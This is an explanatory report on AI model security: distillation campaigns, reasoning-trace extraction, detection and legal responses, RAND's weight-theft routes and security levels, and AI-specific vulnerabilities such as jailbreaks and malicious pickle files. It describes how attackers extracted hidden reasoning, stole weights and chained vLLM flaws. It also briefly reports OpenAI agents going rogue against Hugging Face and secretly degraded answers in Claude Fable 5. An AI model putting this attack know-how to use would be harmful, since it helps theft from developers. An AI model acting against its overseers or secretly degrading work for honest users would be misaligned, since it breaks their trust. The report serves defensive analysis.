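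The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The documents Reuters reviewed fit the agencies' wording fairly well, since Chinese policies encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but don't tell companies to distil American models.

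Outsiders can't check the developers' logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. But several parties have made overlapping accusations. OpenAI separately linked a campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also objected to DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for a training run, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits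 changes to the model's architecture.

Sokhansanj argued in July that the February counts don't fit the official view, because DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than the other two companies and yet makes some of China's most powerful models. The September figures weaken this argument, since DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in the earlier disclosure. They don't refute it, because DeepSeek had built its reputation well before then. (The agencies allege that it was already distilling in late 2024.)

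The period after distillation became harder provides better evidence. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of more effective safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But in the same week as that report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size because of a new design.

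In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation measures mainly to slow the later stages of training, which produce updates between major releases, while a shortage of chips affects pretraining. The quantities support this. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens, a very large amount for fine-tuning but a small fraction of the trillions used to pretrain leading models. Distillation can therefore save a developer a great deal of work, but it doesn't replace the computing power and engineering that a strong base model requires.

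### Hidden reasoning that came out

Leading developers usually hide reasoning traces or show only a summary, because the traces are useful to competitors. Distillers have tried asking for them indirectly. DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces plausible reasoning that may differ from what Claude used to reach the answer.

Other attacks tried to extract the real reasoning traces. Some providers send the hidden reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so the model can continue where it left off. The customer can't read the reasoning, but the model can, and a model can sometimes repeat what it reads, as leaked system prompts show. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that tried to exploit this. The attackers did not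 break the encryption itself. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts worked. Independent researchers showed that such attacks were possible against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by getting a weaker model to write out a stronger one's reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the researchers could no longer do this after the providers had acknowledged their report. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a related flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw had let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces from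 one OpenAI model to another.

Providers can fix these flaws more thoroughly than jailbreaks, because ordinary software decides which model may receive which encrypted text. Anthropic has since stopped customers from editing some of the conversation history and separated its older models from its newer ones, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

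### Account checks and rate limits

A limit on the number of requests per account works against a distiller with few accounts. The reported campaigns had thousands:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba's busiest day | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | at most about 860 |
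| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | about 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 a day |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning, two days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | at most 4 |

A busy programmer's coding agent could easily make several hundred requests a day, so any daily limit low enough to stop Moonshot's forwarding would make the service useless for ordinary customers.

Identity checks raise the price of each account. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most. But a grey market of resellers, which ChinaTalk calls the "transfer station economy", exists to get around such checks. The US agencies also found that operators whose access was blocked switched automatically to another route.

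Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. This seems the most promising account-based defence, because a distiller needs many examples of the same skill and can't easily make them look unrelated. It also requires close monitoring of customers. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, Anthropic quietly introduced a mechanism in March 2026 that looked for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxy connections, then withdrew it after a researcher discovered it.

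Distillers are rare among customers, so most alarms will be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If 25,000 of a provider's 5 million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 49,750 honest customers' accounts.

### Watermarks

A watermark does not prevent copying but may help to prove it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, and the model slightly favours green ones. If half the tokens are green at each position, ordinary text of T tokens will contain about T/2 green tokens. A text with g of them gets the score

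z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is from chance. With 560 green tokens in 1,000, z is 3.8, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 texts.

A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a faint preference for "green" tokens, the ones that the watermark makes more frequent. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such traces in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. With enough output, a tester can detect even a tiny preference. If 50% of tokens would be green by chance, a student that chose them 50.5% of the time would score z = 10 over a million tokens.

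However, a distiller can have another model paraphrase the answers first, which weakens the watermark. Detecting the watermark also doesn't show who collected the text, since watermarked answers spread across the public web and may enter anyone's training data. Watermarks are probably most useful as supporting evidence alongside account records.

### Secretly altered answers

The three agencies also recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A distiller may then spend weeks training on slightly worse answers, whereas blocking them would alert them to open another account.

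Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that weakened its help with developing advanced language models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* describes the safeguards as a response to distillation, but they also affected people doing other work. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile" in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

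Within two days, Anthropic made the safeguards visible but kept the restriction. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The objection to secrecy is strong. In the example above, secretly altering answers for every flagged account would give worse answers to 49,750 honest customers, who wouldn't know to complain. Some might put faulty code into a product. A determined distiller can detect the changes by sending the same questions through several accounts and comparing the answers. Secret alterations may therefore do more lasting harm to customers than to distillers. A provider can avoid most of this harm by visibly refusing, asking for proof of identity or withholding only the reasoning, since an honest customer can then appeal or go elsewhere.

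### What the law covers

No US law specifically forbids distillation, and Sokhansanj finds that most kinds of intellectual property law apply poorly to it. Distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and text written by an AI has no copyright unless a person contributed enough to it. Distillation by itself also doesn't use a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and it is hard to claim such efforts for answers that anyone with an account can get.

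Sokhansanj added that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence in July that they could. Anthropic provided some in its September report, which accuses Moonshot of recovering Claude's full reasoning traces. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning now looks considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers, though no court has settled the question.

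Distillers often break a contract, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Breaking these terms is not usually a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that an improper purpose doesn't make permitted access illegal. But a provider that detects distillation normally closes the account, and someone who then returns under a false identity is getting around a barrier to access. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising basis for legal action.

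Court cases are of limited use against companies in China, so American officials have turned to sanctions. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. A House committee advanced a bill with sanctions powers in April, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that adding companies to the list would be "on the table". By mid-October, the government had not listed any company for distillation. Chinese officials told American officials in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

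## Theft of weights and research know-how

Distillation produces only an imitation of a model. Stealing the weights themselves, or the know-how behind them, requires breaking into the developer's systems or getting help from an insider.

### Where the weights are and who can reach them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. During training, the weights are spread over a large cluster of chips, and the training program regularly saves copies to storage. Researchers load copies to fine-tune or study them. The developer's staff use the finished model, and customers use other copies through the API. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

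Customers cannot read the weight file, but researchers often can, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users full access to the weights. An attacker can steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, even if every other copy is well protected.

### Thirty-eight routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them in real attacks on other kinds of systems.

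| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about |
| Misusing real credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login system |
| Bypassing access control | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Using a prompt to make a system run the attacker's code |
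| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a device's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer installs |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Attackers choose their route, so excellent network security does not make up for an unlocked server room. Some routes are also cheap, since a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer sells for $180.

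RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Recruiting one is easier than many people assume, because spies can hide who they work for. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, a spy can pose as someone who wants to slow it down and present the theft as a way to help.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and defines a security level for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their study of algorithmic insights. The budget for each class is an upper limit for one operation, and each level includes everything below it.

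| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main additions for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Encryption, access logs, a second login step |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; outside penetration tests |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | A few central copies; no direct reading of the weights; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
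| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that keep the weights encrypted |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and $1 billion | A completely disconnected network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

The leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind in a year, but only a handful of the fifth.

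To illustrate how attackers differ, RAND (2024) estimated in its announcement of the study that an amateur might have a chance below 20% of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a chance above 80%. These estimates are for a single operation against a company with level 1 security, and success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attackers, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. If 20 amateurs each have an independent 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

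RAND assumes that strong attackers will know of flaws that nobody else has found, so any one defence may fail without warning. It therefore recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker who takes over that account faces only one layer.

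Experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data gives the security team far more time to notice a theft of model weights. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief can copy a one-terabyte file in under three hours. If the developer caps all outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, copying the same file takes 100 days.

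A thief may need only part of the file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with weights rounded to 4 bits. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 25 days |
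| A quarter of the rounded weights | 62.5 GB | about 6 days |

RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller. The limits it suggests are much stricter than 10 gigabytes a day. At level 4, all connections out of the protected area should together carry no more than about 5% of the file's size in a year, and the hardware should enforce this, for example through cables that can't carry data any faster. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so even the smallest theft in the table would take 15 months.

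The cap also limits the model's answers, which leave through the same connections. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 137 megabytes a day, enough for 34,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at four bytes per token. This might be enough for a single server, but not for a data centre that serves the public. The developer could apply the cap to each server separately, but then an intruder who controlled many servers could take a different piece of the file from each.

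This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. A cap seems easiest to justify for research machines, which do not have to serve millions of customers. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher who runs their own code on the weights. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. Fifty working together would need 20 months, or just over five weeks if they took only a quarter of the rounded weights.

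### Encrypted weights and short access lists

Disk encryption does not protect weights while a model is running, because the chips must compute with the decrypted values. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the chip. This area generates the decryption key and never releases it, and it runs only code that the developer has checked and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, computes the answer and outputs nothing else. An administrator who copies the server's disk or ordinary memory gets only encrypted data.

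The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement. In mid-2024, however, the versions available for AI chips were not ready for large-scale use and did not protect against physical tampering. A flaw in the approved code could also expose the weights. The sealed devices proposed for security level 5 would go further by storing the weights permanently inside a tamper-proof case and allowing only questions and limited fine-tuning, but RAND knew of no such device.

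Limiting access to the weights leaves attackers fewer people to bribe, blackmail or deceive. At level 3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

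The number of people with access matters less if the developer restricts what each person can do. These restrictions need careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a researcher extract them all by calling it repeatedly. Background checks and training help too. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

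### A secret that fits in a conversation

The limits on outgoing data would not stop the theft of an algorithmic insight. Someone who explains a training technique for half an hour speaks about 4,500 words, or around 27 kilobytes of text. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, that much data could leave in a quarter of a second. The thief could also memorize the explanation and send no data at all.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to insights with the help of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Most were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so their judgements are probably more reliable about how spies work than about how much a restriction would slow research.

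How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people must know it to do their work, the forms it exists in, and whether outsiders can work it out from a product's behaviour. The same training recipe may exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one. Outsiders could easily see that models had begun to reason before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

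The study lists 44 routes for stealing research know-how, in the same nine categories. Unusual access, physical access and human intelligence account for 25 of them, compared with 15 of the 38 routes for weights. Some spying methods that could not copy a terabyte file can still reveal an idea. A commercial directional microphone can pick up speech from 150 metres away, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from a video of a vibrating crisp packet. Someone on a train can read a researcher's laptop screen.

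The workshop participants were most worried about people, including employees who give away secrets unintentionally. AI researchers are used to discussing technical problems at conferences, and a skilled questioner can make an interrogation feel like a friendly conversation between colleagues. Staff who leave also take their knowledge with them. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a Chinese national with planning to steal AI technology from a large US technology company. The accused, a former employee, had allegedly uploaded confidential information and then left to start a new company.

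The experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Basic security is therefore worth having even if the developer cannot yet stop an attack by a state.

### Why compartments do most of the work

A developer can't keep an insight in one guarded place, so it has to limit how many people and machines have it. Suppose each person who knows an insight has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63% if 1,000 people know it, but 3% if only 30 do. If the developer also divides its insights between groups, one leak reveals only part of what it knows.

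At level 2, compartments are informal, and teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what, code names, and software that enforces the lists. At level 4, the developer encrypts each compartment separately, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one compartment from opening files in another. A spy hired by the developer would then have access to only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers.

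AI tools can bypass these divisions. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest code from a project that the user isn't allowed to see. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would therefore ban coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines.

Strictly compartmentalizing information also conflicts with AI research, which often requires combining insights from several areas. A developer can choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Whichever levels it chooses, the weights need some protection because they can reveal part of how the developer made them.

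### How well the leading developers are protected

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. According to Proto Thema, the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

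There is still good reason to believe the ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had also conceded in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the required level. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and criminal gangs, so a company that falls short of it may be vulnerable to them as well as to foreign states.

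In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that protecting advanced models is a matter of national security and requires companies and governments to work together. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. The reporting contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

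OpenAI already had some of the measures that RAND recommends. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a policy called "information tenting", under which only staff with clearance could discuss the model that became o1. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection, and checked biometric data before granting access. Biometric checks belong to RAND's level 4 for insights, but a company must also have the more basic measures to reach that level.

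Research know-how can easily end up in chat software, outside the controls meant to protect it. In October 2026, testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat service, through flaws in third-party products, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192*. Anthropic does much of its work in Slack, so an intruder there might read about a technique without getting near the model weights. Developers also have to guard against AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents went rogue and targeted the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).

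In May 2024, RAND named seven measures that developers could introduce within a year, including fewer copies, shorter access lists and programmes against insider threats. Most belong to level 3 or below. Two and a half years later, if Rosen is right, the two companies had still not completed level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

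### What tighter security costs

Even level 3 slows research, because staff lose direct access to the weights and have to rebuild tools that depend on it, including some that safety researchers need to find out how a model works. At level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can inspect them. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required security review, so the developer would have to secure it at great expense or write its own.

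The higher security levels for insights also restrict employees' private lives. Level 4 includes limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and reviews of what employees publish. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require employees to live on site. Some researchers would surely rather work for a competitor than accept such restrictions. The workshop participants mostly agreed that defending against leading states requires strong, expensive protection, but they disagreed about whether particular secrets are worth the expense.

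Developers can't postpone the decision until a theft seems imminent. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months (War on the Rocks, 2025). Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on data-centre security, warned that dozens of sites could be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Today's models will probably be obsolete before a developer that starts now reaches level 5, so the case for starting depends on how dangerous or valuable its models will be several years from now.

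Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. If a company reviews every publication for leaks, other researchers see less of its work and have more trouble checking its safety claims. Compartments can also keep employees from noticing a danger that only someone who knows about several projects could see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but employees can report only what they are allowed to see.

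On the day the ratings appeared, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, but RAND's level 4 bars third parties from the weights and from the area that holds them. The two aims can be partly reconciled. Evaluators who only need to query a model don't need access to the weights. Those who want to study its internal workings could send their own code into the protected area and receive only the results, under the same kind of monthly quota as the developer's researchers. A gigabyte would be enough for measurements and test scores. The developer would have to vet these evaluators as carefully as its own staff and make a formal exception to the ban. It should not be able to use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results.

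## Which risks are peculiar to machine learning

Bribing an employee to copy a model's weights is ordinary industrial espionage. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is peculiar to machine learning because it works only if those answers carry some of what the original model learned. Security researchers disagree about how many AI risks fall into each category. If most are conventional, developers can rely on existing security practices, such as numbering flaws and issuing patches. Otherwise, those practices will miss some serious problems.

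### How far ordinary software shares the difficulties

Nobody can write an exact rule for which photographs show a dog, or which chemistry answers are too dangerous to give, the way a programmer can for what a sorting program should output. Much ordinary software also lacks a full specification. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separates flaws that a crash or an automatic checker can confirm from those that no automatic test can, such as a missing permission check. Noticing that a check is missing requires knowing who was meant to see the data, but once the owner has decided that, a programmer can turn the decision into an exact rule. Separating school chemistry from weapons advice still takes judgement, even after a developer has written pages about where the line falls.

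Programmers can usually fix a software fault by changing particular lines of code. They can't fix a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusal, in this way, and a reworded prompt may defeat further training or a new filter. Ordinary patches can fail too. Users of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can choose not to run code that comes with a model. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes a flaw that made vLLM run such code without checking the user's choice, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes two files that overrode that choice. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls an override of this kind an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws. However, programmers can search vLLM's code for every place that touches the setting, while no such search will find every jailbreak.

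The same attack can also work on models from different makers that share no weights, as transferred adversarial examples do. Ordinary products from different companies often have the same flaw because they contain the same library, and independently written programs can inherit a mistake from a faulty standard. When a library has a flaw, a company can check it against a list of the libraries in its products and wait for the maintainers to release one patch. Inconsistent names make this matching harder, as Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told a forum of the CVE Program (2026), which numbers publicly known software flaws. No list of components shows which models share a weakness, so somebody has to try the attack on each model, and each developer has to find its own remedy.

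A rival can train an imitation of a model directly on the model's answers. Some ordinary products can also be copied through permitted use. Someone who sends enough queries can copy most of an online database, and a rival can rebuild a spreadsheet program by studying what it does, but still has to write the program. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes model copying to unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, and therefore to the application around the model. That explanation fits attacks that use token probabilities, which a provider can withhold, but it is less convincing for distillation from plain text, because the text is what customers pay for.

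Data can be hard to delete from an ordinary system because copies survive in backups and logs, but each copy is a separate item that somebody can find and delete or put behind a permission check. A secret in a model's weights has no separate location, and attempts to make the model unlearn it can leave traces. NVIDIA would handle leaks of such secrets at the level of the whole system, with measures such as differential privacy or query monitoring. However, a company that only uses the finished model can't add differential privacy, because the developer has to apply it during training.

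Finally, testing can only estimate how often attacks on a model will succeed. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Tests of ordinary programs also cover only a sample of inputs and can miss faults that appear only when two operations coincide, but engineers can sometimes prove that a particular fault is impossible for any input. The nearest equivalent for neural networks, randomised smoothing, gives guarantees only for small changes to an input.

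Most of these are differences of degree. The closest to a difference in kind is that the weights have no place where a secret can be deleted or a permission checked. A jailbreak may have no exact definition, no faulty line of code, no common patch and no test that proves it has gone. A bug in ordinary software seldom has all four problems at once.

### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

Attackers may not need to exploit any of these peculiarities, because AI products also depend on ordinary software. Only one of RAND's nine categories of ways to steal weights is specific to AI. That category includes five routes, and two of them, finding existing flaws in machine-learning software and tampering with its supply chain, are familiar methods aimed at a new target. RAND counted possible routes rather than actual losses. It left out poisoning and most prompt injection because they are less likely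 to help a thief reach the weights, and its experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

Published flaws are mostly conventional too. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1,340 (1.05%) concerned traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 670 (0.52%) concerned attacks on AI itself. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related records, about three times Maugeri's total, so the totals depend heavily on what counts as AI-related. Maugeri's two-to-one ratio probably understates the share of model flaws, because most jailbreaks never get a CVE number. Neither count measures losses, so they can't establish that ordinary weaknesses cause most of the damage, though that is plausible.

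They certainly can cause severe damage. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, published in February 2026 in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker could take over a server running vLLM:

1. The attacker sends an invalid image, and the server replies with an error message that contains an address in its own memory.
2. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make them hard to guess. The leaked address cuts the number of guesses needed from four billion to about eight.
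3. The attacker combines this with a separate flaw in an image decoder, which writes data beyond the memory reserved for it, and can then run code on the server.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs no account and no action by a user. The attack doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but an attacker who controlled the server could access the model's weights and users' prompts.

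A model file can contain hostile code. Many developers save models as pickle files, which hold instructions for rebuilding an object in the programming language Python. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that whoever controls these instructions can run any code on the computer that loads the file. According to figures it cites, monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Safer formats exist, but *PickleBall* (2025) warns that developers who convert a model often keep the old pickle file.

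*DITTO* (2026) collected files from recent, popular repositories. Hugging Face's scanners had labelled 5,840 of 8,859 pickle files safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. If the scanners are right, clearly malicious files are rare among popular models, but users who see "caution" on about a third of files may start to ignore the warnings.

Software that should block hostile files has had bugs. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted mode that is supposed to load only weights. In versions up to 2.5.1, a model file could still run code in that mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). vLLM had a security check written as an "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an attacker could therefore publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run code on a server that used optimised mode.

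Attackers can also corrupt the packages that developers install. On 30 April 2026, Lightning AI warned that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. In its advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, the company told users to replace all exposed keys and rebuild affected systems. The malicious code also used the credentials it found to try to spread to other packages, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026).

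The company was still looking for the cause on 12 May. The security firm Safety concludes in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the upload data fit the use of valid publishing credentials outside the normal release process, but don't show how the attacker got them. Public records differ on the package's name. OSV lists it as pytorch-lightning, while Safety found the malicious versions only under the related name lightning. A company that searched for the wrong name could have missed them.

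### From report to repair

A CVE number lets a researcher, a supplier and a customer know that they are talking about the same flaw. Many of the organisations that assign the numbers are suppliers dealing with their own products, as CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* explains. This works well for the vLLM bug and badly for a typical jailbreak:

| Step | Memory bug in vLLM | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
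|---|---|---|
| Report | To the program's maintainers, with an input that triggers the fault | To the developer, often through a separate safety channel, and again to every other developer whose model is affected |
| Number | CVE-2026-22778 | Usually none |
| Repair | New code in version 0.14.1 | Further training, a changed filter or closed accounts |
| Closure | The user installs the corrected version | The attack success rate falls to a level the developer accepts |

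A vLLM user can tell from the version number whether this bug is still present, but a customer of a hosted model has no similar way to check whether a weakness has been fixed. Even the developer may know only that the reported prompt and some variations of it no longer work.

Many companies don't invite reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting any flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, as did 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking accepted reports of that.

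Piao and colleagues also collected the vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws. OpenAI wrote that some issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Google's argument is reasonable if someone gets a chatbot to swear, but if a user gets help with a weapon, the victims are other people. Some companies that offer no reward for reports of AI flaws still accept them through another channel.

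OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVE numbers. It also generally doesn't number flaws on its own servers, so a jailbreak of ChatGPT is excluded on both grounds. Practice varies between companies. EchoLeak, the prompt injection attack on Copilot, has a CVE number even though Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

The organisations behind the catalogues also concentrate on the software around the model. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, covering prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group that wrote it emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had a similar focus in its advice on prompt injection that December.

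MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE list, also keeps a catalogue of the types of weakness that lead to flaws. Its April 2026 edition has only four entries in the category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. They cover adversarial examples, unchecked output from generative models, hostile text in prompts and unsafe settings for running a model. According to the guidance for the entry on prompts, which CIRCL reproduces, a jailbreak may have a different root cause, so it is unclear where jailbreaks belong. MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses they exploit.

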